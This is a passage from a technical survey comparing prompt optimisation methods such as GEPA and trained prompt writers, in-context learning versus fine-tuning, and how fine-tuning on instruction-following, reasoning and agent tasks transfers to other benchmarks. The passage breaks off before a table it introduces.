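A budget of 150 scored answers allows almost no search. With 100 examples, GEPA set aside about 67 for validation. Scoring the seed prompt used 67 answers, and testing and validating one accepted rewrite used another 73, leaving 10. DSPy's *GEPA in depth*, a guide from the makers of a library for building language-model programs, puts the highest preset at about 2,045 scored answers for a system with two prompts and 100 examples. The budget grows with the validation set, which had 490 questions on JustLogic.

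A small budget can still be enough, though. The quick-start example for the GEPA software also stops at 150 scored answers, but it uses GPT-5 to reflect and raises GPT-4.1 Mini's score on AIME from 46.6% to 56.6%. Xiao and colleagues suspect that their own reflecting model was too small to learn from its mistakes.

They also blame the kind of task, arguing that classification requires a view of the whole dataset, while GEPA examines a few errors at a time. But JustLogic is formally a classification task too, with three labels, so the form of the answer can't be the whole explanation. More likely, the difference arises because logic fixes the meanings of "true", "false" and "uncertain". GEPA can therefore find a general flaw in the model's reasoning from a single bad deduction, but it can infer little about what label 2 means from one mislabelled Reddit post.

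Two other studies fall between these extremes. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Evolve*, gave GEPA a small reflecting model but plenty of rounds. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to revise a prompt after seeing the results on a batch of questions, with the improvement in score as its reward:

$$r = \bar{R}(c_1) - \bar{R}(c_0),$$

where $\bar{R}(c_0)$ and $\bar{R}(c_1)$ are the average scores before and after the revision. A revision that lifts a poor prompt from 30% to 60% earns 0.30, while one that drags a good prompt from 80% down to 70% earns −0.10, although 70% is the higher final score.

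Chen and colleagues trained this model on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level exam questions, and tested it on ten subjects from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU. It reached 73.3%, and GEPA, using the untrained version of the same model for reflection, reached 73.0%. Both started from a seed prompt that scored 67.6%. A small reflecting model can therefore produce good prompts if the search is long enough. The scores are probably slightly too high, since they are the best of 25 rounds on the same 50 questions that guided the search. The trained model also saves no calls to the target model, because it was used in its own search, in which the target answered those 50 questions eight times for every revised prompt.

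Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did the reverse in *Cognitively Decoupled Meta-Induction for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They paired GEPA with a capable reflecting model, Gemini 3 Flash, but allowed it only four iterations. Their own system, CoDI, trains a 4-billion-parameter model to turn a few solved examples into a general rule, a procedure of three to six steps, and a note on when the rule applies. A frozen copy of the model then uses that text to answer new questions. The training tasks came from BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of tests.

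| Target | Examples in prompt (%) | GEPA (%) | Trained writer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench tasks left out of training | 53.3 | 56.9 | 63.0 |
| MATH-500 | 63.1 | 61.2 | 76.2 |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that need several facts) | 70.0 | 71.3 | 77.4 |
| ReClor (logical reading comprehension) | 83.6 | 79.8 | 86.6 |

These are the best results so far on unfamiliar kinds of task for a model trained to write prompts. Before training, the same model's rules scored only 38.3% on the unseen BIG-Bench tasks, well below the score from showing the examples instead. The answering model relied heavily on the procedure, and accuracy fell to 2.7% when Wang and colleagues removed it from the format. CoDI's lead over few-shot prompting was 12 points with one example and narrowed as the number of examples grew, much as Prompt-MII's did.

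The comparison with GEPA is less convincing. After four iterations, GEPA scored below ordinary few-shot prompting on two of the four targets, which suggests that its search had barely begun. CoDI beat a short search, but these figures do not show how it would fare against a search with the budget GEPA had on JustLogic.

The four studies suggest that GEPA can work with either a small reflecting model or a small budget, at least on some tasks. Xiao and colleagues tested it with both, along with very few examples and labels whose meaning had to be inferred. Their result is good evidence that a trained writer is better when data and computing power are scarce, but not that trained writers beat prompt search in general.

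### What the target's questions have in common

In their other experiment, which had a clearer winner, Chen and colleagues trained a second model to improve prompts for writing database queries and tested it on five unfamiliar databases from the BIRD benchmark. Its prompts scored 67.3%, compared with 62.8% for GEPA, 62.2% for the untrained model in the same search, and 57.2% for the seed prompt. The trained model also raised the score of a different answering model, already specialised for database queries through RL, from 57.7% to 64.4%.

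They suggest that the gain was larger than on MMLU-Redux because all the questions about one database share its tables and columns. A note on how two tables relate helps with many later queries, while the answer to one economics question rarely helps with the next. If they are right, a trained prompt writer is promising for a payroll company's tickets, because one rule about payday covers many of them, but not for a general-knowledge quiz.

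When the questions share little, the alternative is to adapt the prompt to each question. In *Knowing How to Edit*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict from the wording alone whether a prompt would work for a given question, and used its predictions to guide rewriting. This raised the accuracy of three answering models by 5 or 6 percentage points on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions excluded from training. But the prediction and any rewriting happen again for every question, so they add to $c_{\text{serve}}$ for as long as the system is in use.

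## Do worked examples generalise better in the prompt or in the weights?

A company with labelled tickets can turn them into an instruction, as Prompt-MII does, put them directly in the prompt, or fine-tune the model on them. With 50 or more examples, putting them in the prompt worked better than Prompt-MII's instructions. Researchers who have compared prompting with fine-tuning on the same data disagree about which generalises better, largely because they tested different kinds of generalisation. A capable model draws new conclusions from a set of facts more reliably when the facts are in its prompt than when it has been trained on them. For applying one rule to new inputs, fine-tuning is usually at least as good, provided there are enough examples.

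### Do examples in the prompt still help?

Some instruction-tuned models do worse with examples in the prompt than without. Asai, Kudugunta and colleagues (2023) built *BUFFET*, a benchmark of 15 datasets in 54 languages, and tested models including mT0, which has 13 billion parameters and had been tuned on instructions in many languages. On a representative subset, mT0 averaged 56.4 zero-shot on classification and question answering, but 46.3 with four examples in the prompt.

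Part of the fall came on tasks included in mT0's instruction tuning, such as paraphrase detection, where its score dropped from 90.6% to 60.6%. But its score also fell on entailment, which it had not been trained on, from 48.5% to 36.2%, little better than guessing among three labels. Examples helped mainly where the answer had an unusual form. When the task was to list the names in a sentence with a tag after each one, mT0 scored 0.0 without examples and 7.9 with them.

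Asai and colleagues suspect that mT0 had adapted too closely to prompts without solved examples, because its tuning data contained no other kind. BLOOMZ, a 7-billion-parameter model tuned in the same way, improved from 41.9 to 47.5 when given examples. But BLOOM, the same model before instruction tuning, improved far more, from 29.2 to 45.0. Developers can avoid the problem by mixing solved examples into the tuning data, so the mT0 result reflects how that model was trained more than it reflects instruction tuning in general.

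Newer models may not need examples for a different reason, which is that they already know how to do the task. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Some prompts contained only the problem, and others added "Let's think step by step". The few-shot prompts contained 1 to 16 solved problems, with solutions from either the dataset or the model itself. The table gives the best few-shot score for each source of solutions, regardless of the number of examples.

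| Model | Problem only (%) | "Let's think step by step" (%) | Dataset's solutions as examples (%) | Model's own solutions as examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 | 91.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 | 84.4 |

Mathstral, a model specialised in mathematics, scored almost 10 points lower with the dataset's solutions. Its score dropped much less with its own solutions, which suggests that the harm came from having to imitate someone else's style and format. Llama, a general-purpose model, did much better with the dataset's examples than with the problem alone, but a five-word instruction helped it just as much.

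Examples can also appear to help because they teach a model the format that the scoring script requires. With one dataset example in the prompt, Qwen scored 3.0% under a script that extracted answers using the dataset's own answer marker, but 86.9% when a follow-up prompt was used to get the final number. With 16 examples, the script's figure rose to 81.1%, while the follow-up figure fell to 84.5%. The script's figures alone would misleadingly suggest that the extra examples had taught Qwen arithmetic.

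In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) found the same fault in widely used scoring software. After correcting it, they compared zero-shot prompts with eight-example prompts on GSM8K and MATH, a harder set of problems. For recent models, zero-shot prompting was usually as good or better, whichever of seven methods they used to choose the examples. Weaker and older models, such as Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 2 7B, still gained from examples. Solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoner, made better examples than the usual ones but rarely lifted the Qwen2.5 models above their zero-shot scores. Qwen2.5 72B did about as well when the researchers replaced half the tokens in its examples with "XXX", so it probably made little use of the examples.

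Examples may help least in mathematics, because the answer to a sum doesn't depend on who compiled the dataset, unlike many judgements about whether a remark is sarcastic. *TextReasoningBench* (2026), a study of text classification, reports that four examples raised Qwen3 8B's score on a sarcasm dataset by 10.3 points when the model answered directly and by 10.1 when it reasoned first. On AG News, a dataset of news stories, the gain for direct answers was 7.8 points. Larger models gained less, and on one dataset of questions classified by type, examples lowered Qwen3 8B's score by about 4%.

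In this respect, the payroll company's tickets are more like the sarcasm dataset than GSM8K. Example tickets should therefore still help models trained by RL to write long reasoning before each answer, although neither of the two mathematics studies used such a model to answer the problems.

### Examples borrowed from elsewhere

A user with no examples from the target task might borrow some from another task. But an example shows both a method and a form of answer, and either may be wrong for the target. That may be why including solved chess puzzles in the prompt did not measurably improve Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite's play in whole games, though the prompts also contained written advice.

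Models can also copy accidental patterns in a set of examples. Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, gave Llama 3 8B pairs of whole numbers below 100, each labelled "Baz" or "Rud". When plotted on a graph, the two groups fell on either side of a straight line. When the examples strictly alternated between the labels, the model gave every new pair the next label in turn, regardless of the numbers, even if the pair's correct label was in the prompt. Less regular orders had little or no effect. A borrowed set of examples may have other patterns, such as very short answers or one common label, and a model could carry those over to the target.

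Taking worked examples from another dataset for the same task is a smaller step. The best-known early comparison of prompting and fine-tuning used examples of this kind.

### The same model on both sides

Several studies in the early 2020s concluded that in-context learning held up better than fine-tuning on unfamiliar data, but they typically compared the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with fine-tuned models about 500 times smaller. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023)ompared the two methods on the same models, using seven OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters and no instruction tuning. In the main test, each model received 16 solved examples, either in its prompt or as training data for 40 passes. The researchers repeated this with ten different draws of examples.

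The examples came from two entailment datasets, RTE and MNLI. The target was part of HANS, an entailment dataset designed to detect models that rely on shared words. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer thanked the judge", although the words are identical. HANS is therefore a harder variant of the source task. Since the prompts contained only source examples, this is not few-shot use on the target as defined earlier.

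With RTE examples, fine-tuning beat in-context learning on HANS by 12 percentage points for the model with 6.7 billion parameters and by 11 for the one with 13 billion. With MNLI examples, it led by 9 and 8 points. At 30 billion parameters, the two methods were about level, with fine-tuning 2 points behind when the examples came from RTE and no different when they came from MNLI.

Fine-tuning's lead at the middle sizes is partly due to how poorly prompting worked. With MNLI examples in the prompt, most models did about as well on HANS as if they had always given the same answer. Only the largest model did well, and only in four of the ten draws. The choice of examples also had a large effect on the results of both methods.

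Mosbach and colleagues nevertheless conclude that fine-tuning does better at 30 billion parameters too. The difference seems to come from how they chose among the versions of each model saved during training. The figures above use the version that scored best on the source data, while their more favourable charts use the one that scored best on HANS itself, which requires labelled target data. A user might not need much of it, though, because with a 13-billion-parameter model, scores on 50 target examples had a correlation of 0.99 with scores on the whole target set.

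Giving both methods the same data matters as much as giving them the same model. In *BUFFET*, a fine-tuned mT5 model with 580 million parameters averaged 61.2 on classification and question answering, close to ChatGPT's 64.6 with examples in its prompt. For most of the tasks, however, the mT5 model had trained on large English datasets before training on a few examples in each target language. When it trained on those few examples alone, it averaged 40.7. The English data, which ChatGPT's prompts did not include, therefore added 20.5 points to the mT5 model's average.

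### Drawing conclusions from invented facts

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested a different ability, whether a model can work out what follows from its data. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash facts either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, and invented those facts so that pretraining could not supply the answers. The prompt held the entire training set or, for the largest datasets, an eighth of the documents, so it resembled reference material more than a handful of worked examples.

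The simplest test reversed a statement. One dataset, from earlier work by Berglund and colleagues, describes fictional celebrities. A training sentence might say that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*, and the test then describes the film's director and offers four names to choose from. The model was almost always right when the dataset was in its prompt, but after fine-tuning it was almost always wrong, even though guessing would have been right a quarter of the time.

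The SFT loss explains most of this. Training on "Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*" makes the film's title more likely after the name, but doesn't make the name more likely after the title. The training set also described a second group of celebrities in both orders, so the model was trained to produce their names after descriptions. In the test, it favoured those names every time.

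Other datasets used nonsense words to test reversed comparisons (if femp are more dangerous than glon, then glon are less dangerous than femp) and syllogisms (if all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, then all troff are yomp). Putting the facts in the prompt worked better than fine-tuning on them in both cases, although its lead on the reversed comparisons was smaller than with the celebrities. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that nonsense words make a long prompt harder to use. When they replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, the score with the facts in the prompt fell considerably.

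The largest dataset, which more closely resembled a real body of knowledge, had 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, with real relationships (dogs are mammals, mammals are warm-blooded) but invented words. Putting the facts in the prompt worked moderately better than fine-tuning for reversals and two-step inferences. Fine-tuning still did better than chance on reversals, perhaps because related facts pointed to the right answer. Someone who has forgotten that eagles are birds can still guess it from knowing that eagles have wings. Neither method did well when the data gave only a category's parent and the model had to infer everything else about the category.

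Model size seems to matter. With the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, fine-tuning worked better than prompting on some of these tests, including the two-step inferences. This fits the OPT results, where prompting matched fine-tuning only in the largest model.

### Adding the conclusions to the training data

Because the model could draw the right conclusions from facts in its prompt, Lampinen and colleagues had it write those conclusions down and added them to the fine-tuning data. They gave it one sentence at a time and had it write rephrasings and reversals of each. Separately, they gave it the whole training set along with one document and had it write out what followed from combining them.

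Fine-tuning on the enlarged data did about as well as prompting on the celebrity test, and better in many of the other tests. It even improved answers to rephrased versions of the original facts. The gain also held for the smaller model.

The remedy changes what the test measures, because once the model has written "glon are less dangerous than femp" and trained on it, that statement is part of the training data and no longer a new conclusion. The model still reasons in a prompt, but only once, before training, so the user no longer has to send the entire collection with every question.

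It is less clear whether this works for procedures. In a preliminary experiment, Lampinen and colleagues invented an operation that resembles differentiation but has its own rules. For example, $35^x$ becomes $x^{35}$, and "sin" becomes "meep". With only a few solved examples, putting them in the prompt worked better than fine-tuning on them. Adding more examples hardly changed the results from prompting but steadily improved those from fine-tuning. Training the model to identify the types of expression before answering helped when there were eight examples and a program wrote the identifications. Identifications written by a language model brought no comparable gain.

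### New strings from an invented grammar

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, removed facts and instructions by using formal languages. A formal language is the set of strings that a grammar allows. In one of those they used, the smallest parts are short runs of digits, such as "31" or "123", which higher-level rules combine. They gave 18 base models, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, up to 1,024 valid strings and tested whether the models could recognise new ones.

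To test whether a model had learned the grammar, Ghosh and colleagues checked whether it gave valid strings a higher probability than invalid ones, which they made by adding, deleting or replacing one token. A low loss on valid strings would not have been enough evidence, because the loss on nearly valid strings falls too. Their score, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen valid string gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen invalid one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

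After fine-tuning on 512 strings, every model scored above 0.99. Scores varied much more between models when the strings were in the prompt. With up to 32 strings, the Qwen and Mistral families averaged 0.78, while the Llama 3 family averaged 0.59. With the same number of strings for both methods, fine-tuning scored higher than in-context learning in most models, and its lead grew as the number rose. In-context learning came close to fine-tuning in Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B. It was also more sensitive to the choice of symbols, and did worst when the same grammar rules were applied to tokens that had barely appeared in pretraining.

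The researchers then tested the models on related languages, made by changing one to five of the grammar's rules. For example, "123" might become "132". The two methods performed about equally, and both did well only when a single rule had changed.

That tie is weak evidence about transfer to a new domain. Neither the prompt nor the training data contained any strings from the changed language, so neither showed that "132" was now correct and "123" was not. The change is closer to the payroll company redefining "urgent" without telling anyone. Ghosh and colleagues recommend in-context learning for unfamiliar languages on the grounds that it leaves the model's general abilities intact, but their scores show no advantage for it.

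Ghosh and colleagues also ran a test on MNLI that is closer to an ordinary change of domain, in which the sentences came from new genres but the definition of entailment stayed the same. Fine-tuning did better on both the familiar genres and the new ones. They take this as a sign that natural-language datasets are poor tests, because models may have seen MNLI in pretraining and the genres may not differ much. Those objections are fair, but fine-tuning also had an advantage that it lacked with the changed grammars, since the rule learned in training still applied.

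### What each test held out

The results conflict less when grouped by what was new in the test.

| What was new | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusions from known facts | Reversals and two-step inferences (Lampinen and colleagues) | Prompt better with the larger model, unless the training data includes the conclusions |
| Inputs, with the same rule | Strings from the same grammar (Ghosh and colleagues) | Fine-tuning usually better, especially with many examples |
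| Inputs, with the same rule | Number pairs (Confavreux and colleagues) | About equal |
| Domain or difficulty, with the same rule | HANS (Mosbach and colleagues) and new genres in MNLI (Ghosh and colleagues) | Fine-tuning better in mid-sized models, level on HANS at 30 billion parameters |
| The rule itself | Changed grammars (Ghosh and colleagues) | Equal, and poor beyond the smallest change |

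It makes sense that prompting works better for drawing new conclusions from facts, because the model processes the facts and the question together. It can find the relevant sentence and reverse it. Fine-tuning stores the facts before anyone asks the question, in a form suited to predicting the training text. This matters less when there is a single rule and many examples, because every example trains the model to do what the test requires.

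Confavreux and colleagues found a possible sign of this difference inside the models. In their test with number pairs, Llama 3 8B reached similar accuracy whether it was fine-tuned on the examples or given them in the prompt, with up to 200 examples per label. But by the middle layers of the fine-tuned model, its internal representations had collapsed into two groups, one for each label. The prompted model kept much more information about the individual numbers. Fine-tuning with LoRA weakened the effect but did not remove it. A model that retains little beyond the label may have lost information it would need to answer a different question about the same input. The researchers did not test this, so the link to poorer generalisation is still a hypothesis.

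For the payroll company, the choice depends on what kind of material it has. If its staff handbook says that changes to bank details close three days before payday, customers will ask about that deadline in many ways, and some questions will require combining it with the holiday calendar. The handbook therefore belongs in the prompt, at least until someone has written training examples that spell out its consequences. Several thousand labelled tickets are better suited to fine-tuning, since each new ticket calls for the same kind of decision.

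The difference in models probably explains part of the result, along with what was new in the test. Lampinen and colleagues used a more capable, instruction-tuned model, whereas the OPT models and those in the grammar study were base models with at most 30 billion parameters. A stronger model makes better use of its prompt, so repeating the entailment and grammar tests on current models might well favour the prompt more.

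### When more examples cannot help

Adding examples to a prompt can't always make up for what pretraining left out. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2025) proved this for a very simple model in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*. Suppose a model learns to estimate house prices from prompts that each list the floor area, age and price of houses in one city. In every training city, price depends only on floor area, though by a different amount in each. If the model is then given a prompt for a city where price depends only on age, it will ignore age however many houses the prompt lists, because training has set its weights to disregard it.

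Now suppose that price depended on floor area in some of the training cities and on age in others. The model can then handle a city where both matter, even though no training city was like that, because the training data included each effect on its own.

In the general version, each task is a list of weights $w$, and the correct output for an input $x$ is $w^\top x$ plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. All the training tasks lie within a limited set of $r$ independent directions. The test tasks lie in directions turned away from these by an angle $\theta$. With unlimited examples, the average squared error is

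$$r\sin^2\theta + \sigma^2.$$

With five directions and no noise, the error is 0 when the test tasks match the training tasks, 1.25 when their directions differ by 30 degrees, and 5 when they differ by 90 degrees. Always answering zero would also give an error of 5. The error arises because the model estimates $w$ from the examples and then discards any part outside the training directions.

If the training tasks come equally often from two such sets of directions at right angles to each other, the dependence on $\theta$ disappears. For any test set between the two, the error comes within $\delta$ of the noise as long as the training prompts contain more than

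$$\left(2(r+\sigma^2)+1\right)\left(\frac{r}{\delta}-1\right)$$

examples, and the test prompts at least as many. With $r = 5$, no noise and $\delta = 0.1$, that means more than 539 examples. This number is enough to guarantee the result, but fewer may do. The researchers also extended the proof to more than two sets.

The proofs assume a single layer of simplified, linear attention trained to optimal weights, with normally distributed inputs and a linear relationship between input and output. Kwon and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a small GPT-2 model on these problems, and again when they replaced the linear relationships with curves built from cosine waves. They suggest that when large language models appear to learn something entirely new from a prompt, the task is often a combination of things from their pretraining data.

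Nobody can list the directions that a real language model's pretraining covers, so the theorem can't predict whether eight payroll tickets will be enough. It gives one reason why adding examples to a prompt might stop improving the results. In the house-price model, more houses in the prompt would not help, but further training on cities where age matters would, because it would change the weights that discard age.

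## How far does fine-tuning on one dataset carry over to other benchmarks?

Fine-tuning can teach a model things that no number of examples in the prompt could, but it changes weights that the model also uses for everything else. In the experiments so far, fine-tuned models usually improved on tasks similar to their training data. Results on other kinds of reasoning problems were mixed, and agents tested in a new environment mostly got worse.

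### Instructions that a program can check

IFEval is the standard benchmark for how well a model follows instructions that code can check. For example, a payroll company might ask a model to answer a customer in at most three sentences and use the word "payday" exactly once. Code can count both, so nobody has to judge whether the model obeyed. IFEval has 541 prompts built from 25 templates for such constraints. By 2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on it.

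Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 constraint templates, which some developers use to generate training data. They built IFBench from 58 other constraints, such as writing every third word in French or using two statements for every question. They added these to 300 unreleased prompts from real users. Two leading models at the time, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%.

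The drop in scores from one benchmark to the other probably overstates the overfitting, because Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately chose difficult constraints. Even a model that had never seen IFEval would do worse at writing every third word in French than at staying under a word limit.

Scores on IFEval and IFBench have since risen. In June 2026, the leaderboard site LLM Stats listed Qwen3.5 27B as the best open model on IFEval, with 95.0%. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 73.1% on IFBench with the plain seed prompt in Oved and colleagues' tests.

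### Training for constraints the model has not seen

Pyatkin and colleagues wrote another 29 constraints for training, which they call IFTrain, and combined them with IFEval's 25. They then trained models with GRPO, giving a reward for each constraint an answer satisfied. Tülu 3, an instruction-tuned model with 8 billion parameters, improved from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench. Within IFBench, scores on constraints about word choice rose from 7.0% to 48.1%, while scores on counting constraints rose only from 45.3% to 53.1%.

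This gain is real transfer, but between similar tasks. The same team wrote both sets of constraints and designed the training set to exercise skills that IFBench also tests, such as copying and counting. The GRPO baseline in the GEPA comparison gained nothing on IFBench, but its training was much shorter than that of Pyatkin and colleagues, who typically trained for about 2,000 steps on sets of 60,000 to 100,000 prompts.

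Training with up to five or six constraints in each prompt worked better than stopping at three, although IFEval prompts have at most three and IFBench prompts at most two. Adding more of IFEval's own templates to the 29 new ones raised the IFEval score. This had less effect on IFBench, though training on the larger and more varied sets still gave somewhat better results there.

Pyatkin and colleagues also varied the numbers inside the constraints. A model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than one trained on the tested range. Training on a wider range that included the tested one worked as well as training on the tested range alone, and often better. They measured this only on IFEval, so the results are evidence about new values of familiar constraints, not about new constraints.

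A high IFEval score did not guarantee a high IFBench score. One GRPO run from the same Tülu model reached 89.7% on IFEval but only 30.6% on IFBench, 14 points below the best run. The starting model also mattered. Llama 3.1 8B, the base model for Tülu 3, reached 54.1% on IFBench when trained to reason before answering, although it scored 4 points lower than Tülu on IFEval.

### Constraints attached to one section

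Each IFBench constraint applies to the whole answer, and the score doesn't measure the answer's quality. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) presents LIFT-Bench, which has a model write a document from an outline, sets separate constraints for each section, and also scores the content. One section might have to be in German and mention "tournament" three times, while another has to explain how teams qualify. Code checks the countable requirements, and a language model judges the content. The judge is imperfect, with an F1 score of 0.73 against human ratings.

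GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 out of 1 on these tasks, but 0.71 on tasks without an outline, where every constraint applied to the whole document. Kimi K3 scored 0.95 and 0.84. GPT-5 Nano did better without an outline, scoring 0.59 and 0.71, so a model's skill at one kind of constraint poorly predicts its skill at the other.

Training on either kind of task, with or without outlines, improved performance on the other. Training Qwen3 32B only on outlined tasks raised its score on tasks without outlines from 0.604 to 0.805. Training on a mixture of both, with the same total amount of data, raised it to 0.896, so outlined tasks alone gave about two-thirds of the mixture's gain. On outlined tasks, training only on tasks without outlines gave a little under half of the mixture's gain.

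Transfer to other benchmarks was much weaker. The table shows results for Qwen2.5 7B after Goldstein and colleagues trained it on either IFTrain or their own training set, LIFT-Train. AdvancedIF and ComplexBench are instruction-following benchmarks written by people, and checking their requirements often takes a judge.

| Benchmark | Before training (%) | After IFTrain (%) | After LIFT-Train (%) |
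|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

Goldstein and colleagues emphasise the last two rows, where IFTrain lowered the scores and LIFT-Train raised them, but all of those changes are under 2 points. The more important result is that neither training set helped much on the other's benchmark. A gain of 40 points on LIFT-Bench came with a gain of less than one point on IFBench.

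### Reasoning problems from six domains

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, tested transfer between less similar tasks. Their collection, GURU, has 92,000 problems with checkable answers in mathematics, coding, science, logic puzzles, simulation (such as predicting a short program's output) and questions about tables. These are domains only in a loose sense, since the form of the answer changes too. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time. They also trained each base model on all 18,000 problems together.

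Mathematics, coding and science scores improved after training on other domains. Scores on logic, simulation and table questions improved little unless the model had trained on them, although the 32-billion-parameter model made modest gains on tables. Within each domain, harder benchmarks gained less. Training on other domains helped with MATH-500 and with HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, but did much less for AIME or for LiveCodeBench, which has harder programming problems.

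Cheng and colleagues suggest that pretraining had already covered mathematics, coding and science heavily, so any reasoning practice could bring out what the models knew. This fits their finding that the 7-billion-parameter base model caught up with its trained version on AIME problems when each had 64 attempts per problem and a single right answer counted as solving it. RL had mainly made the model more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve. But on zebra puzzles, which require working out who owns what from a list of clues, the trained model solved puzzles that the base model did not.

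Two features of the design may overstate the transfer. First, the models started without instruction tuning, so some of the gain from training on other datasets could come from learning to answer exam questions at all. Cheng and colleagues tried to limit this by training until scores levelled off and by repeating the experiment with the larger model. Second, they kept the version of each model with the best average score across the test tasks, which a user could not do without scored questions from the target task.

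Training on harder mathematics problems did not transfer better to tasks outside mathematics. Training on mostly difficult problems gave an AIME score of 21.7%, compared with 15.8% for training on the full range of difficulty, but the score on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, was 73.1% rather than 82.3%. Results on tables were mixed, with one test 3.0 points lower and another 3.5 points higher.

The model trained on all six domains generally matched or beat each single-domain model in that model's own domain. However, it was trained on just as many problems from that domain and six times as many overall, so the experiment doesn't show that mixing domains doesn't hurt performance when the total amount of data is fixed.

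The researchers also trained a model on all 92,000 problems and compared it with two others that started from the same base model and were trained mainly on mathematics.

| Test | GURU 7B, six domains (%) | Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B (%) | SimpleRL 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 77.3 | 80.8 | 87.0 |
| HumanEval | 82.6 | 67.4 | 58.1 |
| HiTab (questions about tables) | 74.2 | 54.1 | 50.4 |
| Zebra puzzles | 39.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
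| IFEval | 35.8 | 32.7 | 36.7 |

The mathematics models kept their lead on MATH-500 but did very poorly on zebra puzzles. The broader training made little difference on IFEval, which was outside the six domains. All three models scored less than half the 74.7% that Pyatkin and colleagues measured for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B.

### Agents in an unfamiliar environment

Agents have more to transfer than models that answer single questions, because they take many actions and have to interpret each result. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* trained agents by RL in one of four text-based environments and tested them in the others. The environments were ALFWorld (household chores), WebShop (finding a product that fits a description), Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing a box to a target) and SciWorld (laboratory experiments). All the agents started from a Llama 3.1 8B model that had already been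 through SFT on runs from every environment except Sokoban. The table gives success rates.

| Trained by RL in | ALFWorld (%) | WebShop (%) | Sokoban (%) | SciWorld (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

Every agent improved greatly in the environment it was trained in and got worse in all three others, even when the environments were superficially similar. ALFWorld and SciWorld both involve moving and using objects in rooms, yet training in ALFWorld reduced SciWorld performance more than training in a shopping environment or on an abstract puzzle did.

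The researchers settled on two properties of the training environment as predictors of smaller losses: how much text describes the situation at each step, and how long a plan the task needs. They estimated plan length from the number of steps an agent took, counting each failure as 50 steps. SciWorld and Sokoban, which caused the smallest losses, had the longest runs, at about 44 steps, and fairly long descriptions. ALFWorld caused the largest losses and had by far the shortest descriptions, at 1,572 characters, compared with at least 2,851 in the other environments. Four environments are too few to establish a rule, and the researchers call this evidence indicative.

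They then tested the effect of longer descriptions directly by adding irrelevant details in half of the training runs. An agent in ALFWorld might read that a monitor in the room shows a shopping page. Across two starting models, success in unfamiliar environments rose in 11 of 15 comparisons, fell in 3 and stayed the same in 1. The largest gains were almost 10 points. Only one of the 15 results exceeded the score before RL, so the extra text usually reduced the loss without preventing it.

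Having the agent write out its reasoning before each action sometimes mattered more. The agent trained on ALFWorld completed 30.5% of WebShop tasks when it was trained and tested with written reasoning, and 1.0% without it. This gap was hard to predict from its ALFWorld scores. With the other starting model, the agent without reasoning did slightly better in ALFWorld and almost as badly in WebShop. But several agents did better on Sokoban without written reasoning.

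### Less data, better exam scores, worse instruction following

Fine-tuning can also improve one kind of benchmark at the expense of another when the data is general. Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, selected 10% of a large instruction dataset by testing how well each example worked as a demonstration. For an example $a$ and a related question $x_b$ with answer $y_b$, they calculated

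$$\text{IFD}(y_b \mid x_b) - \text{IFD}(y_b \mid a, x_b), \qquad \text{IFD}(y \mid x) = \frac{\text{PPL}(y \mid x)}{\text{PPL}(y)}.$$

Perplexity (PPL) measures how poorly the model predicts a text. IFD is therefore low when including the question makes the answer much easier to predict, and the difference is positive when the example makes it easier still. Han and Huang averaged this difference over five varied questions, giving more weight to less similar ones, and kept the highest-scoring examples that did not duplicate one another.

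They did this for two datasets and fine-tuned two base models on each. The figure before each arrow is for training on the full dataset, and the figure after it is for training on the selected tenth.

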